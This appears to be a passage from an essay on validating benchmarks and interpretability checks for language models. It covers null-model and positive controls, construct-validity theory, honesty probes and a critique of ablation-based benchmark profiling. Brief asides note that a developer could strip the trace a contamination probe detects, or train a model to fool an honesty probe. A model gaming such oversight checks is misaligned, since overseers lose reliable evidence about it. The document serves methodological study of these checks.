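Internal checks can also produce false positives. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analyses of the time identified spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. A scan divides the brain into many small regions. When researchers test each one separately, a few will match by chance, and these analyses had not corrected for the number of tests.

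*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a neural network with random weights as the counterpart of the dead fish, because it has learned nothing. The article collects reports in which probes, sparse features and even causal methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. In its own example, a probe on a random version of BERT, an early language model, did better than chance at predicting whether a film review was positive. Different words produce different activations even in a random network, and the probe can learn which activations go with positive reviews.

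The article acknowledges that the comparison with brain imaging is therefore limited. A correction for multiple tests would have removed the salmon's apparent emotions, but it would not remove a probe result that is far above chance in both the trained network and a random one. Such a probe does predict the label, and the mistake is to conclude from this that the trained network learned the concept.

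To catch this mistake, the article recommends that researchers repeat their analysis on null models, which lack the mechanism they claim to have found. They can randomize all the weights or only those of certain layers, rotate the activations at random, use a partly trained model, or shuffle the labels. Each method tests something different. For instance, randomizing the layers but keeping the learned token representations tests whether the information was already available from the words. If k of B random networks do at least as well as the real one, the p-value is (1 + k) / (1 + B). A real network that beats all of 100 random ones gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01.

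With this test, probes for sentiment on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Failure to beat a null model is another negative result that doesn't show information is absent, so BERT may still contain information about sentiment. The article warns against concluding absence in a similar experiment on parts of speech, because much of the information is already in the token representations and survives the random layers.

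A random-network control would help settle the doubt about LogitTrace. A random network can't have memorized any AIME problems, so if a detector trained on its activations could separate the old problems from the new ones, the detector would have to be relying on differences in the text. He et al. report no such control.

More broadly, the article proposes treating an interpretation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure an explanation's errors. They would then report how uncertain the result is and include every explanation that fits equally well. For a negative check, this means reporting the check's sensitivity.

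### A positive control, step by step

An evaluator can measure a check's sensitivity with a positive control, for example to find out whether the check can detect that a model was trained on the test.

1. She prepares new test problems that the model cannot have seen, and makes 120 copies of the model.
2. She trains 60 copies on a random selection of these problems with their answers. She trains the other 60 for just as long on different problems in the same style, so that the check can't succeed merely by noticing extra training.
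3. She confirms that the planting worked by giving all the copies the selected problems. The contaminated copies should score higher, and the difference shows how much memorization raises the score.
4. She fixes the layer, the form of the detector and the alarm threshold. A colleague who doesn't know which copies are contaminated then runs the check on all 120 in random order.
5. She reveals the list and counts the detections in each group.

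If the check detects 57 of the 60 contaminated copies, its estimated sensitivity is 95%. Because 60 copies is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 86% to 98% by the Wilson method. She also has to report how many clean copies the check flags, because a check that flags everything has perfect sensitivity but is useless. The averaging detector that He and colleagues tried came close to this, flagging 88% of contaminated problems and 87% of clean ones.

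The interval assumes that the 60 cases are independent. Planting all 60 problems in a single copy and counting how many the check detects would require only one training run, but anything unusual in that run could bias all 60 results in the same direction. The interval would then be too narrow.

She can use the same procedure for a shortcut if she knows how to teach it. For the keyword shortcut, she could train copies on problems in which "altogether" always means addition, then test them on problems in which the word is misleading. Copies that wrongly add the numbers are using the shortcut, and she can count how many of them her check detects.

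### Does the 95% apply to an ordinary model?

The interval from 86% to 98% covers only chance variation among copies that the evaluator made in the same way. She trained her contaminated copies on the exact problems many times, just before the check. A commercial model's training might have included a problem only once, as a paraphrase, early in a long period of training, and no formula for confidence intervals accounts for that difference.

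The evidence so far suggests that internal checks can miss test questions that were in a model's training data. Braun discusses two sets of questions that other researchers deliberately inserted into a language model's training data, one set once and the other twice. A probe built by Liu and colleagues ranked seen text above unseen text 69.8% of the time on a standard test, although that test split the texts by date, which probably helped the probe. On the inserted questions, its score was 54.0% after one exposure and 51.9% after two, where guessing gives 50%. Braun's own method, which subtracts what differences in the text alone would produce, also found no contamination in models that certainly had it. One of his results looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in the subtraction.

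Braun therefore recommends reporting a detection floor with every negative result, which is the smallest number of exposures at which the check detects contamination 80% of the time. Researchers measure this floor on models they trained and then apply it to the model they want to judge, a step Braun calls the weakest link in the procedure. He thinks a floor measured on a model with 410 million weights will not hold for one with 70 billion, because larger models memorize more.

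An evaluator can reduce how far she has to extrapolate by planting single exposures as well as repeated ones, using paraphrases, continuing with ordinary training afterwards, and working with models from the same family as the one under test. If sensitivity stays near 95% under all these conditions, she can reasonably expect something similar in the uncontrolled model. If it drops to 20% for single exposures, a negative result is almost no evidence against them, as the Bayesian example with the less sensitive check suggests. None of this protects against a developer who wants to hide contamination. Braun notes that a developer can easily remove the trace that a linear probe detects while keeping most of the benefit to the score.

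A check that is too weak to tell whether a model memorized a single problem may still work on a whole benchmark. Braun traces this approach to Maini and colleagues. Suppose a check flags 10% of memorized problems and 5% of all others. On a benchmark of 1,000 problems, it would flag about 100 if the model had memorized them all and about 50 if it had memorized none, and chance would very rarely produce so large a difference. But if the model had memorized only a tenth of the problems, the check would flag about 55, which is too close to 50 to distinguish. The evaluator would also need to know the false-alarm rate on problems that the model has not seen but that are otherwise just like those in the benchmark. Few benchmarks have such problems available, so Braun suggests that benchmark makers hold back a random part of the problems at release.

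### Did memorization change the score?

Researchers who know that a model memorized some problems can try to disable the recall by ablation and see whether the score falls. If it doesn't, the model may be able to solve the problems without remembering them, in which case the score needs no correction. The ablation may also have failed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a disabled one, so a second route to the stored answers could keep the score up. The contaminated copies from the positive control can help distinguish these cases. Ablation should lower their scores on the planted problems to those of the clean copies, and if it doesn't, it has not removed the recall.

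New problems give the most direct evidence about the score. GSM1k is a set of 1,000 problems commissioned to match GSM8K in how often people solve them, how many steps the solutions take and how large the answers are. Braun reports that some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the leading models of the time showed little or no gap. If a model shows no gap, and GSM1k is no easier than GSM8K and was not in the training data, then memorization did little to raise the model's GSM8K score, whatever the result of an internal check.

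A model that scores higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k might have memorized GSM8K problems or adapted to their format by training on similar ones, or GSM1k might be harder in a way its makers didn't control for. Scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. A negative result from an internal check that can detect even weak memorization would make memorization of individual problems unlikely. Researchers would then have to find out whether the model had adapted to the format or the two sets differ in difficulty.

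## What would it take to confirm what a test measures?

A model's GSM8K score can pass every check for memorization and still not measure reasoning. To confirm that it does, a developer first has to say what makes a test a measure of a construct such as reasoning. Theorists of testing have given three main answers since the 1950s, and how much a finding from inside a model counts as evidence depends on which answer the developer accepts.

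### A place in a network of laws

Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard. An examiner who wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test can give both to the same pupils and compare the results. Anxiety has no such standard, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how psychologists could validate a test without one. They held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs, and they called the whole system of laws a nomological network. Some laws connect constructs with each other, and others connect them with things people can observe, such as sweating palms. Without some laws of the second kind, the network could not be tested against evidence.

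Their invented example is a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means no linear relation.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might also measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, at 0.55 with how badly painful electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. X has almost no correlation with social class or career goals, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. Psychologists could then be substantially confident that X measures anxiety, provided their theory of anxiety explains the correlations they found and predicts none that they looked for and didn't find.

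The near-zero correlations rule out a rival explanation, and the positive ones support the claim that the test measures anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl thought this support could never be complete, writing that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

On this theory, an internal finding adds one more relation to the network. Cronbach and Meehl counted studies of how people work through a test as evidence, and they mention a study that resembles ablation. The psychologist Stanley Porteus found that patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his maze test but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and he argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planning. He assumed that the surgery had damaged the patients' ability to plan, and he needed other evidence to support that. Researchers who disable part of a language model and see its GSM8K score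 fall likewise need other evidence that the part is involved in reasoning, and so far they have few other findings to connect it with.

An internal finding can still be more useful than another benchmark score. Cronbach and Meehl, like Campbell and Stanley, gave more weight to evidence of very different kinds. Two benchmarks of word problems, for example, might share a flaw that a measurement of activations lacks.

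When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault. Suppose researchers expect a model to use the same components on two reasoning benchmarks, but find no shared components. That result alone can't show whether one benchmark doesn't measure reasoning, reasoning consists of several separate abilities, or the method missed the shared components.

People also have to agree on the network before they can agree on what the evidence shows. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it doesn't. Developers testing for honesty have the same difficulty if one counts only false statements as dishonest and another also counts misleading omissions.

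Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists use nomological networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### An argument for each use

Messick's view that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score led to a second theory, which Freiesleben calls the inferential account. The measurement theorist Michael Kane later refined it. Messick and Kane ask whether the evidence supports the inferences people draw from a score, including inferences about how to use it. An evaluator following Kane writes out these inferences as a chain and looks for evidence for each one.

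In the GSM8K case, the developer first infers from the model's answers that it solved a certain share of these problems. This requires the answers to be marked correctly. The developer then infers that the model would solve about the same share of similar problems, and next that it would cope with problems outside school arithmetic. Finally, a customer infers that it is safe to let the model check invoices. An internal check that rules out memorization supports the second inference, since memorized answers would not help with new problems, but it gives the customer almost no reason to accept the last one.

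Researchers who follow this theory can therefore use an internal finding to confirm one inference without taking a position on whether reasoning exists inside the model. But the third inference depends on what reasoning is, and Freiesleben objects that the theory offers little help with that. He notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Freiesleben also repeats an older complaint that the theory is too broad, because once ethics and consequences count towards validity, it is hard to say when anyone has established it.

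### An attribute that causes the score

The third theory, from *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), is that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A mercury thermometer measures temperature because temperature is real and makes the mercury expand. *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* (Hood, 2009) contrasts this theory with Messick's view because the theory makes validity a property of the instrument. A thermometer could therefore be valid before anyone had good evidence that it was.

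This theory gives internal checks the largest role they could have. A psychologist usually has to infer from test results that an attribute exists, but a researcher with access to a model's weights can look for it, change it and see what happens to the score. If she found a mechanism that did what a theory of reasoning describes, and the GSM8K score rose when she strengthened it and fell when she weakened it, she would have direct evidence on both of Borsboom and colleagues' conditions.

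A drop in the score when she disables a mechanism isn't enough to confirm that the test measures it. If she disabled the components that read digits, the model would fail nearly every GSM8K problem, but that wouldn't make GSM8K a test of digit reading. She also has to show that the mechanism is the reasoning itself, not just something the model needs to take the test.

She also has to decide which differences in scores she is trying to explain. People mostly use GSM8K to compare models. Changing a mechanism inside one model shows what that model's score depends on, but two models might have equally good versions of the mechanism and still get different scores because one misreads long sentences. To confirm that the benchmark ranks models by reasoning, she would need to measure the mechanism in many models and show that differences in the mechanism cause the differences in their scores.

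*Valid for What?* objects to the idea, from *The Concept of Validity*, that a causal link could make a test valid regardless of what people use it for. It argues that different research purposes require different properties from an instrument, so any account of validity has to mention the purpose. A clinical thermometer responds to temperature but is useless in an oven. Similarly, a probe that tracks honesty across thousands of conversations could be good enough to compare two versions of a model but too unreliable to decide whether a single answer is a lie.

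### Freiesleben's case for the network

Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's theory suits language models best. His main objection to the causal theory is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways people associate with reasoning. He thinks anyone who claims such an attribute exists has the burden of proof, and he considers three ways they might respond.

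They might appeal to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, but Freiesleben considers the behaviours it has explained so far too narrow to settle the matter. They might instead conclude that if the attribute doesn't exist, nobody should speak of measuring it in a language model. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do, whether or not the words refer to anything inside the model. A third option is to identify a model's capability with its behaviour, but a model's behaviour on one kind of task generally doesn't cause its behaviour on another, so this leaves them with correlations, which is roughly what the nomological theory already offers.

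His alternative starts from human psychology. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which he says is widely regarded as the best-supported framework in the field, arranges mental abilities in three layers: narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build benchmarks for the narrow tasks, combine them into a weighted score for each capability, and calculate how the scores correlate across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence scores. Psychologists struggle to give the same people enough tests for this, but researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same models.

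The first results don't fit the human pattern well. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory. Either the benchmarks are faulty or reasoning and working memory are related differently in models than in humans. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because few of them have been rigorously validated, but he accepts that a network for language models may differ from the human one.

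### The realist reply

Philosophers call the causal theory realist because it treats the attributes psychologists measure as real. Hathcoat calls this view psychometric realism in *Validity Semantics*. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Several different attributes might produce the same network of correlations. Freiesleben replies that real causes would produce systematic correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition. He thinks the fit still partly justifies using the vocabulary where no such cause exists.

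A realist can make this objection more strongly about language models. Larger models trained on more data tend to do better at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will correlate across a list of models. A benchmark of memorized trivia would probably correlate with a benchmark of reasoning. A positive correlation between reasoning and working memory scores is therefore weak evidence about what either test measures, because the correlation the network predicts would appear even if both scores mostly reflected size. Adjusting statistically for size may help, but intervening inside a single model avoids the problem, because the model's size and training stay the same while one component changes.

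She can also answer the complaint that the results are narrow. If researchers have found how a model adds numbers and can make its answers go wrong by altering that mechanism, they have good causal evidence about a test of addition. The same evidence doesn't yet exist for reasoning, but that may only be because reasoning is harder to study.

This reply seems right for narrow constructs, but it leaves open whether "reasoning" names one mechanism, many mechanisms that work together, or a loose family of procedures with little in common. If it names a loose family, interpretability research could never find the attribute, and a realist would have to say that GSM8K doesn't measure reasoning in language models because they have no such attribute. Freiesleben could still use the word. The two sides might agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether the test is valid.

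### Can interpretation itself be an evaluation?

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) would give internal evidence a more independent role. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, they argue that an account of a model's internal workings could evaluate the model directly, since two models can behave identically while one uses a sound procedure and the other a brittle shortcut. They think interpretation could do this if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, but they don't think current methods meet that standard.

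A claim is falsifiable if some test could prove it wrong. Lee and colleagues say that many claims about internal features fail in practice because intervening on the feature changes several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or works no better than intervening on some other feature. They also report successes, such as a study of knee X-rays in which researchers trained a model to predict a set of medical concepts and then base its diagnosis on them. When experts corrected the predicted concepts, the diagnoses improved significantly, as they should if the model uses those concepts.

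To explain reproducibility, Lee and colleagues use the example of a program that has to choose a grammatical gender when it translates "the doctor" into Spanish. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a single unit in the network whose activity makes the translation masculine. The unit might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which wouldn't. Researchers can't tell which from the training data, but they could find out by testing the program on a text about a woman who is a doctor or a man who is a nurse. Their interpretation therefore has to hold outside the data in which they found it, and it has to lead to a prediction that the rival interpretation doesn't share.

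Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none meets all of them. They rate probing as reproducible, and as possibly falsifiable and predictive. They rate sparse features as not reproducible, partly because the features researchers find depend on the text they used to find them.

Different analysts may also reach different conclusions from the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) concludes that evidence about circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a task, does not hold up under reasonable changes to the analysis. The paper covers one model and one task, so the problem may be smaller or larger elsewhere. It proposes that researchers list every analytic choice a competent analyst could defend, run all the combinations, and report what share of them lead to the most common conclusion. A regulator could use that share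 without deciding which analysis was correct.

Confirming what a test measures requires meeting the three standards, but a claim can meet them all and still be about the wrong thing. "This unit responds to men" could be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a researcher who had labelled the unit "gender bias" would still be mistaken. Lee and colleagues give an example from language inference, where a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In popular datasets, models could often get the answer from one sentence alone, but later researchers found that models trained on both sentences did not necessarily use this shortcut. Its presence in a dataset had looked like proof that it explained high scores, but researchers needed evidence about the models themselves to learn how they worked.

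### What an internal measurement has to pass

Suppose a researcher has trained a probe and wants to call it a measure of honesty. The probe becomes a validated internal concept when independent evidence shows that it tracks honesty and not just something correlated with honesty. The literature on tests suggests five kinds of evidence. The probe should agree with independent measures of honesty, differ from measures of similar properties, and separate groups that ought to differ in honesty. Changing the activations it reads should also change how honestly the model behaves, and the probe should keep working in new settings.

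In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske devised a way to examine the first two together. They pointed out that every score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the method she uses. To separate these influences, she has to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations.

One of their examples comes from a study of schoolchildren published in 1934. The children rated their classmates on honesty, courtesy and other traits, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of courtesy, but at only 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test. This suggests what psychologists call a halo effect, in which children rate the classmates they like highly on everything. Someone who saw only the ratings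 might have thought instead that honest children are courteous.

The same method works for a probe. In the invented example below, a researcher collects 500 conversations with one model. Graders score honesty by comparing what the model told the user with what it answers when nothing in the prompt encourages a false answer, and they rate politeness separately. One probe then measures honesty from the model's activations, and another measures politeness. Each number in brackets is a reliability, which is the correlation of a measure with a repeat of itself.

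| | Honesty, graders | Politeness, graders | Honesty, probe | Politeness, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, graders | (0.85) | | | |
| Politeness, graders | 0.20 | (0.88) | | |
| Honesty, probe | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.90) | |
| Politeness, probe | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.65 | (0.92) |

Campbell and Fiske first require that different measures of the same trait agree. Here they do, with correlations of 0.55 for honesty and 0.60 for politeness. These values should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are 0.15 and 0.12 here. They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured the same way, too. They are higher than the graders' correlation of 0.20 between honesty and politeness, but lower than the probes' correlation of 0.65. Something about the probes, perhaps a sensitivity to long or formal answers, affects both their honesty and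 politeness scores. Finally, Campbell and Fiske require that the traits show the same pattern of relations whichever method the researcher uses, and she would need at least three traits to test this.

A researcher who had looked only at the 0.55 would have reported that her honesty probe worked. Cronbach and Meehl suggest a rough way to calculate how well it works. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If honesty is by definition unrelated to politeness, and the politeness probe doesn't itself respond to honesty, then at least 42% (0.65²) of the variation in the honesty probe is irrelevant to honesty. Agreement with the graders gives a tentative lower limit of 30% (0.55²) for the relevant part, so honesty would account for between 30% and 58% of the probe's variation. The lower limit is tentative because the graders and the probe might agree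 partly for reasons unrelated to honesty.

Psychologists still use these matrices, though with more elaborate statistics. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which proposes an updated version, the statistical models often fail to converge on an answer, and researchers disagree about which model to use and where a trait ends and a method begins. The boundary between trait and method is likely to be a problem with language models too. For example, a researcher might reasonably treat the length of an answer as part of either the method or the behaviour.

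Known-groups tests provide a third kind of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes towards the church on which churchgoers and other people scored differently. If the groups had scored the same, the scale would have been in serious doubt. But some people attend church reluctantly, so the groups' scores should overlap, and a perfect separation would be suspicious. For the honesty probe, the researcher could compare conversations in which the model is instructed to mislead the user with similar conversations in which it isn't. If the probe separated them perfectly, she should suspect that it was detecting the instructions. Researchers have run a known-groups test on measures of evaluation awareness.

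Causal influence matters because a probe can read information that the model never uses. If the researcher steers the model along the probe's direction, the honesty of its answers should change while their politeness stays about the same. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar question about coaching. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and her work at school, the change in score supports the test, but if it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of ability. Likewise, if steering made a model more truthful on one honesty benchmark and nowhere else, that would suggest the researcher had found something specific to that benchmark.

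A well-known internal concept has already failed the last requirement, transfer. Lee and colleagues describe how researchers used sparse features derived from chat-formatted text to find a concept for refusal, which reflected a model declining a request. The concept did not carry over to features derived from ordinary web text, even though the underlying model was the same. An evaluator who wants to use a probe on a new benchmark needs to test it on text unlike the text that produced it, before she sees which result would suit her.

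### Labels from the tests in question

Most of this evidence depends on someone already knowing which answers are honest. The researcher trained her probe on labelled examples, and the labels came from graders, a dataset or a behavioural test. If she then uses the probe to validate a behavioural test of honesty, her argument may be circular.

Suppose the graders tend to mistake confidence for honesty, so the probe trained on their labels learns to detect confidence. The benchmark relies on similar graders, so it also rewards confident answers. The researcher finds that models with high benchmark scores have high probe readings, and concludes that the benchmark measures honesty. But she would have found the same agreement whether the benchmark measured honesty or confidence, so it gives her no reason to favor either explanation. Research on abilities has the same problem, because researchers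 often use a dataset named after an ability to locate the components for it.

Campbell and Fiske's matrix doesn't remove the circularity, because it assumes that the methods are reasonably independent. They defined validity as agreement between measurements of the same trait by methods as different as possible, and reliability as agreement between very similar methods. A probe trained on graders' labels looks very different from a grader, but it may have learned the graders' mistakes, so for validating the graders it could be closer to a second grader than to a new method.

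### What the history of thermometers shows

Early makers of thermometers had a similar problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed a thermometer they already trusted. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang, describes how they solved it. They first accepted simple instruments that agreed with the sense of hot and cold, which was rough but mostly right. The instruments proved more consistent than touch, so people began to trust them over touch when the two conflicted. Later investigators improved the instruments by comparing them with each other. In the 1840s the physicist Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed well, so he preferred air. Chang calls this process epistemic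 iteration, in which each stage relies on an imperfect earlier one and then corrects it.

Cronbach and Meehl had used the thermometer for the same purpose, and added a case from psychology. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale first gained acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' judgements. Decades later, when a child scored 135 and three teachers called him stupid, psychologists trusted the score and asked what had misled the teachers. Cronbach and Meehl called this lifting ourselves by our bootstraps, and thought it legitimate.

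A probe could improve on its labels in the same way. Suppose it disagrees with the graders on 60 of 1,000 new answers. The researcher could investigate those 60 with evidence that neither the probe nor the graders used, such as documents showing what information the model had when it answered. If the probe was right in 45 of them, she would have grounds for trusting it over the graders on similar cases, even though it was trained on their labels. If it was right in only 15, she would have learned that most of its departures from the graders' labels were mistakes. The other 940 answers can't show which is more accurate, because the probe and the graders agree on them. She should still check a sample of those, because both may be wrong about the same answer.

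So circular training doesn't make validation impossible, but validating measures of honesty or reasoning depends on conditions that thermometry met and language models may not. Agreement between mercury and air thermometers was informative because mercury and air expand for different physical reasons. But probes, steering and sparse features all use the same activations, and researchers often choose the examples for all three from the same datasets. Researchers can reduce the overlap by drawing labels from different sources, such as by training one probe on factual statements and another on models' reports about their instructions.

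Thermometer makers also had fixed points, such as melting ice, that people in different cities could reproduce without already having a good thermometer. The boiling point of water varied more than they expected, and they had to refine it, but it was stable enough to start from. Deliberately contaminated copies of a model can serve as fixed points for memorization, but nobody has an equivalent for honesty.

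The melting point of ice also stayed the same while people learned to measure temperature. But if developers train a model to produce reassuring readings on an honesty probe, they may change how the model represents dishonesty without making it more honest, and the old evidence for the probe would then no longer apply. Even without such training, each new model needs its own probe and new evidence that the probe works. Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by studying an open model whose weights stay fixed, so that different groups can correct one another's measurements of it over several years.

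## Can a mechanism inside a model show that a benchmark tests reasoning?

In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) look for the links that Freiesleben found missing between structures inside a model and complex capabilities such as reasoning. They disable the weights that matter most for one ability, such as deductive reasoning, and measure how far the model's score falls on each of ten benchmarks, including GSM8K. If a score falls sharply, they conclude that the benchmark draws on that ability.

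### Ablating one ability at a time

Kim and colleagues adapt ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Five are kinds of reasoning that also appear in human tests: deductive, inductive, analogical, quantitative and spatial. The others are temporal reasoning, commonsense reasoning about causes, recall of stored knowledge, recall of details from a passage, and understanding how the people or things in a passage are related. For each ability, they had o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 2,000 questions, each with four answer options. A deduction question gives premises from which only one option follows.

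They then look for the weights that matter most for each set of questions. They train the model further on the questions and record, for every weight, how quickly the model's error would change if that weight changed slightly (the gradient). They multiply the gradient by the weight and ignore the sign, which gives a rough estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were zero. They need the further training only for the gradients, so they discard the trained model and go back to the original.

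Kim and colleagues set the highest-scoring 1.024% of the weights in the original model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) to zero. In a language model, MLPs process each token separately, while attention layers move information between tokens. The researchers left attention alone because damaging it ruins the model. When they zeroed the top 1.024% of all weights for quantitative reasoning, including those in attention layers, GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.3% to 9.0%. Zeroing only MLP weights lowered it to 74.2%, and the model still wrote fluent English. They tried shares from 0.001% to 4.096% and chose 1.024% because it was the smallest with a clear effect specific to the ability.

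Finally, they calculate an Ability Impact Score for each ability and benchmark:

(baseline accuracy − ablated accuracy) ÷ (baseline accuracy − chance accuracy)

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, and 60% after the ablation. Guessing would get 25%, so the score is (0.80 − 0.60) ÷ (0.80 − 0.25), or about 0.36. The model has lost just over a third of its advantage over guessing. A score near 0 means that performance on the benchmark hardly depends on the zeroed weights, and a negative score means that the model did better without them.

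### What GSM8K depended on

The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. The table gives the scores for the benchmarks GSM8K, LogiQA (questions about logical passages), BIG-Bench Logical Deduction, and HumanEval (writing computer programs).

| Ability ablated | GSM8K | LogiQA | Logical Deduction | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall | 0.091 | −0.010 | 0.047 | 0.266 |
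| Semantic relationships | 0.087 | −0.007 | 0.045 | 0.328 |
| Analogical reasoning | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| Deductive reasoning | 0.075 | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.047 |
| Recall from a passage | 0.072 | 0.021 | 0.033 | 0.149 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.227 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.060 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.130 |
| Commonsense and causes | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.044 | 0.273 |
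| Inductive reasoning | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.050 | 0.168 |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.046 | 0.243 |

GSM8K depended most on knowledge recall and semantic relationships, and no more on quantitative reasoning than on spatial reasoning. LogiQA depended most on temporal and commonsense reasoning, and noticeably less on deduction. Kim and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks draw on several abilities, and that labels such as "math" or "logic" do not adequately describe what a benchmark tests.

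The differences behind these rankings are small. The gap on GSM8K between knowledge recall and semantic relationships is, by the formula, about three problems in a thousand, and the gap between the highest and lowest abilities is fewer than forty. The scores have no error margins, so we can't tell whether a repeat would rank the abilities in the same order. The negative scores, which Kim and colleagues attribute to knowledge leading the model towards wrong answers, are also small. The largest, −0.010 on LogiQA, is less than one percentage point of accuracy.

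Some of the published scores also don't follow from the published accuracies. Ablating recall from a passage lowered GSM8K accuracy from 77.3% to 73.5%. Kim and colleagues put chance at zero for GSM8K because it has no list of options to guess from. The score should therefore be 0.049, but they report 0.072. On Natural Questions Open, a test of factual questions, the same ablation lowered accuracy from 17.9% to 12.0%, which gives a score of 0.33, but they report 0.088. Within each benchmark, the scores that can be checked are off by roughly the same factor, so the order of abilities may still be right, but comparisons between benchmarks are less reliable.

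To see whether the profiles held for other models, Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compared the models' profiles on a scale from 0 (no abilities in common) to 1 (identical). The scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64. Kim and colleagues call the profiles broadly consistent because every score exceeds 0.5, but 0.5 isn't what unrelated profiles would score. By their formula, a profile spread evenly over all ten abilities and one spread evenly over only five would score about 0.69.

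They also asked ten volunteers, all postgraduate students or early-career researchers, to read 50 questions each and choose the ability that each question required. The volunteers picked the intended label 92.2% of the time, ranging from 74% to 100% across the abilities. This is good evidence about the content of the questions, but it doesn't show how Llama answers them.

### A label borrowed from other questions

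The label "deductive reasoning" originally describes 2,000 questions. Kim and colleagues then apply it to the weights that matter most for those questions, and to any benchmark whose score falls when they zero those weights. Mechanistic Validity's *Philosophy of Science*, part of an online framework for judging claims about model components, distinguishes observable facts about a component from the theoretical name a researcher gives it. Researchers can observe that certain weights score highest on the deduction questions, but the claim that these are the weights for deduction is a theory.

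The theory could be wrong because Llama may answer many of the deduction questions by picking the option that best matches the wording of the premises. The highest-scoring weights would then be the ones that match wording. Any internal measure whose labels come from a test risks this circularity. All ten sets also use four answer options, so some weights may score highly because they help the model choose between options, which GSM8K doesn't require.

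Even if the weights carry out deduction on those questions, they may do something else on a benchmark. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that a component used in two tasks can respond to different facts in each, and its output can affect later components differently.

The quantitative reasoning results give a particular reason for doubt. The questions for this ability are word problems that need several steps of arithmetic and include numbers the model should ignore. They resemble GSM8K more closely than any of the other nine sets. If the method worked as intended, zeroing the weights for these problems should have hurt GSM8K more than zeroing the weights for almost any other ability, but the effect ranked sixth, level with spatial reasoning. Kim and colleagues take this as a discovery about GSM8K. It could equally mean that the method failed to find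 the weights used for arithmetic, or that other weights took over when those were gone. Campbell and Fiske's first requirement was that two measures of the same trait agree, and the results for the word problems and GSM8K barely do.

Kim and colleagues do not report two experiments that would help to decide the question. One is to give each ablated model the ten sets of diagnostic questions and see whether it does worst on the set whose weights they zeroed. The other is to zero the same number of randomly chosen weights, much as other researchers use random networks to check a probe.

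### Damage to shared parts

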